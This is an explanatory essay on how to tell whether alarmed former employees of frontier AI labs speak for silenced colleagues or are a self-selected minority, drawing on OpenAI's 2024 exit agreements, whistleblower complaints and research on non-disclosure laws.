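# Whether leaving a frontier AI lab frees people to speak or selects for unusual views

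## Two explanations for what former employees say, and how to tell them apart

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Over the past few years, a number of their researchers and executives have left and then publicly criticised the companies or warned that AI is heading somewhere dangerous. Many of the warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Former employees are useful sources because they have worked inside a secretive business and no longer depend on it for a salary. It is harder to establish whether their former colleagues share their views.

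On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years researching how to train large models there and at OpenAI. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprinted his announcement, which accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, described dramatic resignations as "not uncommon" in the industry. Several came that February, when CNN (2026) described departing researchers as "loudly ringing the alarm bell on the way out". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in the New York Times about its advertising plans.

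Other people left in the same week without raising an alarm. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted farewells that Tech Brew (2026) described as amicable, and at least five more xAI employees announced they were leaving. CNN could not establish why the co-founders had left. Reporters have little reason to write a story about a friendly farewell or to interview the person who posted it.

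So most of the leavers whom the public hears from are alarmed. Two explanations fit that fact equally well.

According to the silence explanation, former employees say what many current staff also believe but cannot say. Coxon gave a version of this explanation in his post, writing that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Some current staff have publicly said similar things. Two Anthropic colleagues confirmed parts of his post, and two days before it OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

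According to the selection explanation, former employees who speak out hold different beliefs from the colleagues they left. The most worried people quit, or fall out with their managers and lose their jobs, while contented people stay or leave quietly. Anyone who treated those who speak out as a representative sample of the lab would then badly overestimate how worried its staff are.

Both explanations can be true of the same lab. A company might employ a large minority of worried people who keep quiet, and lose a few even more worried people each year. For outsiders trying to judge how much each explanation contributes, it helps to be precise about what former employees are claiming.

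### A timeline, an estimate of danger and a report of conduct

In a short post, Coxon wrote that superhuman systems would arrive soon, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly. Most public warnings combine these three kinds of claim, and a reader who accepts one easily accepts the others.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a similar level of AI, will arrive. A short timeline puts it within a few years and a long one a decade or more away. Timelines are hard to compare because people use the same word for different achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people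 at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two people whose timelines differ by decades may therefore agree about how the technology will develop and only define AGI differently.

An estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe depends on much more than a timeline. It also depends on guesses about whether developers will learn to make very capable systems do what people intend, how rival companies will behave, and whether governments will step in. A lab employee has inside knowledge of perhaps one of these three questions.

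When a former employee reports something a company did, such as skipping a safety test or breaking a promise to give a team computing power, the employee's general outlook matters less than whether it happened.

Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. People who leave in alarm have sometimes seen something alarming, but because disagreement is normal among well-informed colleagues, an alarmed resignation is weak evidence of a secret discovery.

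### Hirschman, Kuran and Schneider

The economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state lets them down. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. He treated loyalty, the remaining option, as closer to a default than a choice. Organisations recover when they listen to complaints and the people complaining could credibly leave. If nobody listens, people tire of complaining and go. This suggests that someone who leaves a lab alarmed will often have complained inside the company first, leaving some trace.

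People may also leave long before they criticise publicly. Adelman's *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, opens with General James Mattis, who resigned as US defence secretary in late 2018 after profound disagreements with President Trump but refrained from public criticism until June 2020. A count of critics among former officials in 2019 would have missed him. The same caution applies to the xAI farewells, since someone who leaves quietly may be content or may be withholding criticism.

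The silence explanation most closely resembles preference falsification, a term the economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined in 1987. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the definitions from his later book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, a public preference is what the person actually conveys to others, and falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. When many people do this at once, each underestimates how many others share their private view, and opinion can seem to change within months once the pressure lifts. The New Republic's review of the book, also titled *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quotes a Hungarian who said a year after the end of communist rule, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere."

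A lab's staff could be in a similar position. Kuran's subjects profess something they do not believe, whereas a researcher who has signed a secrecy contract may say nothing, and outsiders can take that silence for agreement with the company. Pressure can also make people sound more alarmed than they are. In a team where everyone talks gravely about the end of the world, a person who thinks the risk is small has a reason to pretend to agree.

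It is easy to show that people often hide their views, but much harder to show how many are hiding any particular view. Econlib reports on confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88% of whom admitted to having pretended to hold more progressive views than they did to get ahead. The question asked whether they had ever done so, so a student who had done it once, out of politeness, would have answered yes. A survey that found most lab employees had at some time softened their views on AI would have the same weakness.

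The standard reference for the selection explanation is the attraction-selection-attrition model, published in 1987 by the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider. He argued that people are drawn to organisations that resemble them, that organisations pick applicants who resemble the existing staff, and that people who don't fit tend to leave, so the staff grow more alike over time. Evidence for the stages is uneven. *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988) tested attraction on students close to graduation. The researchers measured fourteen personality needs, showed each student videotaped interviews with two invented employers, one that rewarded individual performance and one that rewarded collective effort, and then had the student accept a job offer from one of them. Students who chose different employers differed in only one of the fourteen needs, the need for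 achievement, which the researchers considered weak support. Later work has backed the broader claim that organisations come to hold similar people, but similar personalities need not mean similar beliefs about AI.

Schneider predicted that leavers would differ from stayers, but not that they would worry more. At a company that prizes speed, the person who doesn't fit in may be the one who keeps asking about safety. At Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, it could as easily be someone who thinks the talk of catastrophe is overblown.

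### How a divided lab can look unanimous

Selection can skew what the public hears at three points: who joins a lab (hiring selection), who leaves it (exit selection), and which leavers talk in public (speaking selection). An example with invented numbers illustrates how much each can matter.

In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 staff, 300 are alarmed. In one year, 20% of the alarmed staff leave (60 people), as do 10% of the rest (70 people), so 46% of the leavers are alarmed, compared with 30% of the original staff. If 20% of the alarmed leavers speak publicly, since they have a warning to give, and only 2% of the others do, the public hears from 12 alarmed people and, on average, 1.4 others. About 90% of the former employees the public hears from are then alarmed.

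The arithmetic is clearer in odds, that is, the number of alarmed people for each person who is not:

odds among speakers = odds among staff × ratio of leaving rates × ratio of speaking rates

Here that gives 3/7 × 2 × 10 = 60/7, or about 8.6 to 1, which is the same 90%. The 2 is exit selection and the 10 is speaking selection. Speaking selection matters far more in this example. If everybody left at the same rate, whatever their views, 81% of the speakers would still be alarmed. If instead everybody who left were equally likely to speak, the figure would be 46%.

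The speaking ratio of 10 is a guess, but a large ratio is plausible. People who leave for a better offer have no message for the public, and reporters have no reason to seek them out.

Now imagine a second lab of the same size where 900 people are alarmed. Everyone has the same 13% chance of leaving in a given year, and every leaver has the same 10% chance of speaking out, so there is no exit selection or speaking selection.

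| | Divided lab | Alarmed lab |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alarmed staff | 300 (30%) | 900 (90%) |
| Leavers | 130 | 130 |
| Alarmed leavers | 60 (46%) | 117 (90%) |
| Leavers who speak publicly | 13.4 | 13 |
| Alarmed speakers | 12 (90%) | 11.7 (90%) |
| Staff who remain | 870 | 870 |
| Alarmed staff who remain | 240 (28%) | 783 (90%) |

An outsider who counts the former employees who speak publicly gets nearly the same tally from both labs, about a dozen alarmed and one or two not. More resignations would not help tell the labs apart, because the tally depends only on the product of the three quantities in the formula, and many combinations give the same product. The outsider would have to look at the former employees who said nothing, or at the people who stayed.

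The table also complicates the silence explanation. Even the divided lab still employs 240 alarmed people, twenty for every alarmed leaver who went public. A leaver from that lab could truthfully say that many colleagues share their view, but not that most do, and people who hear "many" tend to remember "most."

Selection can skew views before anyone resigns. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the leaders of AI companies as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI" and notes that they have a motive to hype their work. It still gives their views some weight, because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Staff are presumably selected in a similar way, since someone who thought AGI was a fantasy would have less reason to apply.

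Hiring selection adds one more factor to the formula. If one in ten researchers across the field is alarmed, the odds are 1 to 9. If alarmed researchers are also four times as likely as others to join a lab, perhaps because believing that very powerful AI is possible makes people both worried and eager to work on it, the odds inside the lab are 4 to 9. About 31% of its staff are then alarmed before anyone leaves, which is close to the share in the divided lab.

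### Four tests

No single observation separates the explanations, but four questions narrow things down, and one can put them to any leaver.

Memos, internal messages, old interviews and dated forecasts can help show whether a former employee expressed the same view before leaving. If they argued the point inside the company and made it publicly only after resigning, that fits the silence explanation well. Someone who had been making it publicly for years while employed did not need to leave in order to speak, and looks more like a known dissenter who eventually left, as Schneider would predict. If no earlier record turns up, we can conclude little, because the person may have hidden the view completely, as Kuran's subjects do, or formed it late, possibly after a quarrel.

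What did former employees stand to lose by speaking? Much of a lab employee's pay comes as equity, meaning shares in the company or units whose value follows the share price. This equity vests, meaning that employees earn it in instalments. On a typical four-year schedule, a person who leaves after two years keeps the vested half and forfeits the rest. The sums can be very large. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

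People who leave a lab forfeit their unvested equity whether or not they speak publicly afterward. Forfeiting it shows that they were serious about resigning. A threat to vested equity, like the one in OpenAI's exit agreements, penalizes speaking. Of the two, only the penalty for speaking can explain why other former employees stay quiet.

Contracts also restrict what people can say. A non-disclosure agreement bars someone from revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even with facts that are already public. These agreements affect the three kinds of claim unequally. A former researcher bound by both can usually still say that AGI is five years away, or that AI in general is dangerous, but has to be most careful about what the company did. So contracts explain missing reports of conduct much better than they explain missing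 forecasts. If current employees are keeping quiet about their timelines, the reason is probably something else, such as an employer's approval process for public statements or reluctance to annoy colleagues.

A heavy penalty for speaking is consistent with both explanations. It keeps ordinary worried employees quiet, but it also means that those who speak anyway are the ones who feel most strongly or can best bear the penalty, which makes them less typical. Better evidence comes when a new law or a change in company policy reduces the penalty, and one can see whether many more people voice similar views or hardly anyone does.

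Do stayers agree when they can speak? This is probably the most useful of the four questions, and it concerns the bottom row of the table, where the two labs differ most. A confidential survey with a high response rate would come close to answering it. Individual endorsements are weaker evidence. If two serving colleagues publicly back a leaver, they show that others at the lab share the view, but even the divided lab has 240 people who could have done the same. Serving staff also have reasons to distort what they say. CNN pointed out that AI executives have a financial incentive to hype the power of their products, and a prediction of doom can also advertise that power. Agreement between leavers and stayers is evidence only against exit selection. If the lab hired people who already thought alike, they will agree with each other but may still differ from the rest of the field, so a comparison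 with outsiders is needed as well.

How much selection matters depends on the kind of claim a former employee makes. It matters most for estimates of danger, because no fact inside the lab settles them and the listener is in effect asking how many informed people agree. Timelines can eventually be checked against events, and until then one can check the forecaster's earlier predictions. A former employee's inside knowledge of new models also goes out of date within months. Selection hardly affects reports of conduct, because one unrepresentative employee with the right document is better evidence than a hundred typical ones who missed the relevant meeting. The main concern with these reports is whether the witness has a grievance. According to CNN, OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, became public in February 2026. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT.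 OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague and that nothing she had raised at work played a part; she called the accusation "absolutely false". Polling her former colleagues about the dangers of AI would not show which account is right.

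## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking equity they had already earned. Those who made the promise also had to keep it secret, so outsiders could not tell who had made it or whether anyone had.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, made the agreement public on 17 May, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and he and Leike led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In his farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Leike at first posted only "I resigned", and criticised the company several days later. Before then, people wondered whether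 OpenAI had forced them out or whether they were protesting against a secret project. Former employees who might have known stayed silent, and most of them had probably signed a promise not to talk.

### How the agreement worked

OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity units in a holding company. Once the units vested, staff thought of them as pay they already owned.

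Under an exception in the holding company's incorporation documents, a former employee who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving would lose all vested units. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told staff that the provision dated from 2019. A general release is usually a routine document in which a departing employee gives up the right to sue over anything that happened in the job, often in return for severance pay. A recruit who noticed the condition therefore had little reason to expect the release to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

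When someone left, OpenAI sent them the release and a separation letter containing the same condition. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around the end of May 2024, reproduces the release's main clauses. Besides waiving lawsuits, the signer promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation. This went beyond defamation law, which covers only false statements, because a disparaging statement can be true. The promise had no end date, and the signer agreed to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". Anyone who broke it would owe OpenAI uncapped compensation for any damage to the company and could also lose their vested units.

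In return, the signer got to keep units that they already owned.

Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents to describe how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, even though the equity documents allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and received a warning that refusing "could impact your equity". Seven days left little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk equity that might be worth millions of dollars.

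Most people signed the exit agreements. After one former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat from cancelling his units to preventing him from selling them.

Those two threats are nearly the same for a private company's staff, who can't sell their shares on the stock market as Google's employees can. OpenAI's employees had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional event at which the company lets staff and former staff sell to investors, and the incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part. A person shut out of every tender offer would still own the units but might never turn them into money. The same documents also let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

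Not everyone who left OpenAI faced this pressure. One former employee, who worked there in 2017, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post that OpenAI was then a pure non-profit and gave its staff no equity. The exit agreement still included a non-disparagement clause.

### Altman's apology and the signatures

An OpenAI spokesperson first responded that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

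On 18 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a post. He repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity and never would, but acknowledged that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote that the provision should never have been there, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

The claim that nothing was ever clawed back may well be true, and neither of Piper's reports includes a case in which OpenAI cancelled someone's units. But the threat could work without being carried out, and almost everybody signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known exception, believed when he refused that he was giving up a very large sum.

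Altman's second claim, that he had not known, is harder to square with the documents that Vox published.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the equity holding company, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Loss of vested units without a general release in 60 days; company discretion over tender offers |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Reminder that keeping vested units depended on signing within 60 days |
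| Exit agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy, in exchange for keeping vested units |

All three signatures on the signature page of the incorporation documents were Altman's. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge. The company did not answer directly, and Kwon apologized for the distress it had caused. Kwon had told staff that his team noticed the problem about a month earlier, yet exit papers dated as late as 29 April 2024 still had the old terms.

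Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the clause, but he may not have known, since chief executives sign long legal documents that their lawyers have drafted and may read little of them. The emails to departing staff are harder to explain as an oversight, because somebody at OpenAI was actively using the clause and found a substitute when a former employee challenged it. Which executives knew makes little difference when interpreting former employees' silence, because the people leaving received the letters either way.

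### The release of May 2024

OpenAI confirmed on 23 May that it was releasing most of its past employees from non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a message to former staff, it promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

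It was unclear whether everyone had received the message. The LessWrong post estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported being free of them. It suggested borrowing the idea of a "canary" from internet companies, some of which publish a statement that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. They take the statement down if they receive one, which alerts the public without breaking the law. Former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company could likewise say so, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable.

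Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" the release had been broad. About half a dozen former employees she already knew had told her that OpenAI had released them. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no message. Those who had signed earlier did not always get one, but could get a release by emailing human resources. She also thought someone OpenAI had left out would probably have contacted her anonymously. Her critics answered that people who were still bound could not safely say so, and that it was strange to hear so little from former staff who now worked in AI policy or safety testing.

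People had ordinary reasons not to announce their release. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had released, suggested that most people dislike attaching their names to a controversy and were not planning to disparage their old employer anyway. The former employee from 2017 gave the odder reason that the release covered criticism but apparently not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so announcing it would have meant admitting that the agreement existed. This person wrote to OpenAI for permission before saying anything. OpenAI used different wording with others, telling them it did "not intend to enforce" the whole agreement.

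By the summer, OpenAI was describing the release more broadly. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) cited a 31 July letter in which OpenAI told other senators that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees and had sent them a second message in July. But NDTV reported that OpenAI's promise in that letter not to enforce the agreements still had exceptions.

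Piper's account is probably right for ordinary employees. She had many contacts who could have contradicted her, and OpenAI would have taken a large risk by secretly leaving people out just after apologising. But according to Piper, the mutual agreements covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. Senior people are the most likely to have the bargaining power to get a mutual clause. So the release may have freed hundreds of junior and mid-level staff but left out some of the people who knew most about how the company made decisions.

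It also left OpenAI in control of the tender offers. Asked about this, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The reply covered people who join a competitor but did not address people who criticise the company. Piper argued that OpenAI should also promise not to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for speaking out.

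### Would the agreement have held up in court?

Beth Barnes signed the agreement. After leaving OpenAI, she founded METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She wrote in the LessWrong comments that she later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially on a strict reading of the non-disparagement clause. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

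One weakness of the exit agreements is that OpenAI offered people units they had already earned. Under general principles of contract law, a new promise normally binds someone only if they receive something new in return, which lawyers call consideration. The company could have replied that employees had agreed to sign a "general release" years before, when they took the equity, and that the units were never fully theirs until they signed. But nobody had told them then that the release would include a lifelong ban on criticism. The result would have depended on California law and the exact wording of each document, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

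People also disagreed about how much the agreement covered. Besides the ban on disparagement, it included a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with staff, investors, suppliers and others. The LessWrong post treated the promise as a ban on almost anything that might harm the company's business, which could include writing a critical safety evaluation. Hilton thought the promise only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business relationships for themselves.

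An unenforceable contract can still keep people quiet. Someone with a week to decide and no lawyer may not know that a judge might side with them, and even a successful defence against a company worth about $80 billion would be slow and expensive. OpenAI also did not need a judge's approval to leave someone out of a tender offer. Barnes raised a doubt about whether the release was valid, noting that her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties and that she had received an email.

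### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies' dealings with investors and pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties. An SEC rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, summarises the four alleged violations:

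- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers.

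The whistleblowers' lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. In The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's whistleblower policy already protected employees who made legally protected disclosures and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms. The lawyers did not think this resolved the matter. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its contracts.

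The complaint has had no known public result. The lawyer Stephen Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to it, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that an SEC representative would not confirm that a complaint existed. In August, the Republican senator Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI to list any SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. The SEC has continued to enforce the rule against other companies. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a penalty for the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements made former staff give up whistleblower rewards, much as OpenAI's allegedly did.

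The complaint concerned warnings to regulators, which the public would not normally hear, rather than the public criticism Piper described. It covered employment contracts as well as exit papers. If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI restricted what serving staff could tell the government while stopping former staff from criticising it in public, so a person who resigned in order to speak would have moved from one set of restrictions to another.

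### Anthropic's agreements, and exit terms in 2026

Anthropic faced a similar accusation in mid-2024, when a LessWrong user claimed, based on private information, that it had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum in July. He acknowledged that Anthropic had by default put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in employment contracts outside the United States, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. He said that routine use of the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

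Anthropic's penalty was milder than OpenAI's, because a person who turned down severance gave up an extra payment but kept what they had already earned. But companies mostly pay severance to people they are letting go, who are also the most likely to have quarrelled with management. A term that applies only to them could prevent a good deal of criticism while affecting few employees. As at OpenAI, the agreements were secret, so outsiders learned of them only after someone complained.

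Exit contracts are private, so the public knows about those used in 2026 mainly from the companies' 2024 promises and the behavior of people who left recently. When Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, he accused both of his former employers of recklessness, which is consistent with what McCandlish promised. Much less is public about the terms at Google DeepMind and Meta.

The most recent evidence from OpenAI is three dismissals. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), published on 5 October, reported that the company had fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They had not commented by then, but three days later they posted a letter to OpenAI's leadership on social media, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers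 over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they alleged OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

The letter shows that three people could attack OpenAI publicly within about two weeks of losing their jobs. This could be because the company kept its promise to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, or because it offered them an agreement with such a clause and they declined it. The reporting doesn't settle which. The dismissals concerned confidentiality obligations, which the 2024 reforms left in place. Former employees may now be free to say that OpenAI is careless, but not necessarily to reveal the internal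 documents that would prove it.

### What the silence of former staff can tell an outsider

Before May 2024, someone who noticed how few former OpenAI employees criticised the company might have concluded that most of them were satisfied. The agreement removes the basis for that inference, because neither a satisfied nor a worried person who had signed it would have criticised the company. Praise also becomes harder to interpret. Sutskever may have meant every word of his farewell, but readers who know that a non-disparagement agreement covered him can infer less from its lack of criticism.

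The agreement also changes what outsiders hear from the two hypothetical labs, one in which 30% of staff were alarmed and one in which 90% were. Without any contract, each lab produced about 12 alarmed speakers a year and one or two others. If both adopt an exit agreement that silences nine in ten of the alarmed leavers who would have spoken, and affects nobody else, the 30% lab produces on average 1.2 alarmed speakers and 1.4 others a year, and the 90% lab 1.2 and 1.3. An outsider would hear from two or three former employees a year at each lab, about half of them worried. Both labs would look calmer than they did without the contract, but the outsider still couldn't tell them apart.

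The May 2024 release should have been a good test of the silence explanation, because it greatly reduced the penalty several hundred people faced for speaking out. In early June, current and former staff published an open letter calling on AI companies to protect employees who raise concerns. Business Insider counted nine signatories from OpenAI. One of them, William Saunders, who had quit earlier that year, said OpenAI's requirement that staff sign exit agreements helped lead to the letter. Nine is under 2% of the roughly 500 people who may have signed those agreements, and some of the nine still worked at the company. If hundreds of former employees had been waiting for permission to condemn OpenAI, one might have expected more of them to do so.

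But the May 2024 release removed only one of several reasons to keep quiet. Barnes wrote that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share criticism of the labs beyond a few people they trusted, and that the non-disparagement clause was not the main cause. She blamed confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person learned on the job, and the labs' informal power, such as the ability to stop collaborating with a critic or to make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Researchers also want others to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners. The response to the release is therefore consistent with either a few dozen or a few hundred former employees having something critical to say.

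The clause may never have kept some of them quiet. Barnes had assumed it could not apply to reasonable, factual criticism, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. Hilton thought some people might not have noticed the ban on disparagement when they signed.

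## What happens when the law limits secrecy

In 2019 and 2020, three US states stopped employers from using secrecy contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. The change resembled OpenAI's release of its former staff from their exit agreements, but it is much easier to study because millions of people reviewed their employers online before and after it, as did people in states where the contracts did not change.

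### Employer reviews after the #MeToo laws

California, New Jersey and Illinois passed their laws in response to the #MeToo movement, which had exposed how companies used non-disclosure agreements to keep victims of sexual harassment quiet. California's law, the broadest, took effect in January 2019. It barred employers from making a job, raise or bonus conditional on staff giving up the right to disclose unlawful acts, and it applied to existing agreements. New Jersey's law, from March 2019, covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment, and the Illinois law, from January 2020, covered only new contracts. Companies in all three states could still protect trade secrets.

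In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) used these laws to measure how much criticism the contracts had suppressed. They used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate an employer from one to five stars and describe its pros and cons. In an earlier version, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), they analysed about 3.7 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021.

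Comparing reviews before and after the laws would have been misleading, because the same states passed other workplace laws at about the same time and raised their minimum wages. The researchers therefore also compared industries. A survey of 33,000 workers showed that 41% of those in construction had signed a non-disclosure agreement, against 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. A law that weakens the agreements should change reviews more in the second industry than in the first. To allow for trends that affected particular industries across the whole country, the researchers then subtracted the same difference in the states that had not passed such a law:

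effect = (change in industries with many agreements − change in industries with few) in the three states − the same difference in the other states

Using the exact share of workers with agreements in each industry, the researchers estimated that ratings would fall by 0.27 stars in an industry where everyone had signed, relative to one where nobody had. About 60% of workers had signed, so the typical fall was 0.27 × 0.6, or 0.16 stars, which is 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48. In the version published in 2026, the fall is about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose 24%, and people wrote about 8% more under "cons", while the "pros" stayed the same length.

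In the 2022 version, the fall came from one-star reviews becoming 2.3 percentage points more common, against an average of 14%, and five-star reviews becoming 4.7 points less common, against an average of 32%. Some people had probably been flattering their employers. Among people who wrote more than one review, the same person's ratings were 11% lower once a law was in force, but this group was small, and some of them may have been rating a different employer the second time.

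These results support the silence explanation. Secrecy contracts hid criticism, and more of it appeared when the law weakened them. Reviewers who gave low ratings also became about 20% less likely to leave out their job title, which suggests they had been afraid of retaliation. But the amount of hidden criticism was modest, and the average employer still had more than three stars after the laws changed.

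Sockin and colleagues also detected no difference between the laws' effects on current and former staff. More than half of the Glassdoor reviewers still worked for the employer they were rating, so people there did not have to leave a company to benefit from a weaker contract.

By weakening these contracts, the laws also made it easier to tell employers apart. Employers' average ratings became more spread out within the same state and industry, although the estimates were noisy. Secrecy had made good and bad employers look more alike, as the exit agreement did with the two hypothetical labs.

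### How far the reviews resemble warnings about AI

The researchers couldn't observe when any misconduct happened, so in principle workplaces might have got worse, rather than people becoming more candid. They thought this unlikely, partly because a law that lets staff expose misconduct gives a company less reason to tolerate it. When they assigned the laws to randomly chosen states 500 times, 5% of the draws produced a larger fall than the real laws did. New Jersey's narrow law had no clear effect on its own. News coverage of non-disclosure agreements could account for 20% to 30% of the overall effect, by telling people about rights they might not have noticed.

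The contracts in the study also combined secrecy rules with bans on criticism, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two. The difference matters for OpenAI, which dropped its ban on criticism but kept its secrecy rules.

Reviews of pay and managers are very different from warnings about human extinction. The laws' effect on Glassdoor reviews is probably smaller than their effect on public statements would be, because the reviews are anonymous and a contract constrains people less when their employer can't easily identify them. A researcher who criticises a lab by name lacks that protection. However, the laws protected people who disclosed unlawful conduct, and a lab that trains a very capable model quickly may be breaking no law. California's 2019 law was already in force while OpenAI was using its exit agreements.

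The results are probably more informative about reports to authorities, which lawmakers have since tried to protect in AI. After the three laws, complaints of sexual harassment to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26%, though the 16% increase among women was not statistically significant. Workplace safety inspections that began with a complaint rose by an estimated 43%, but that estimate was also too imprecise to rule out no change, and the pandemic gave people new reasons to complain. Cheng, Li and Yang used a similar design in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* and found a significant rise in safety inspections started by whistleblowers, with a larger rise in industries that relied heavily on the agreements.

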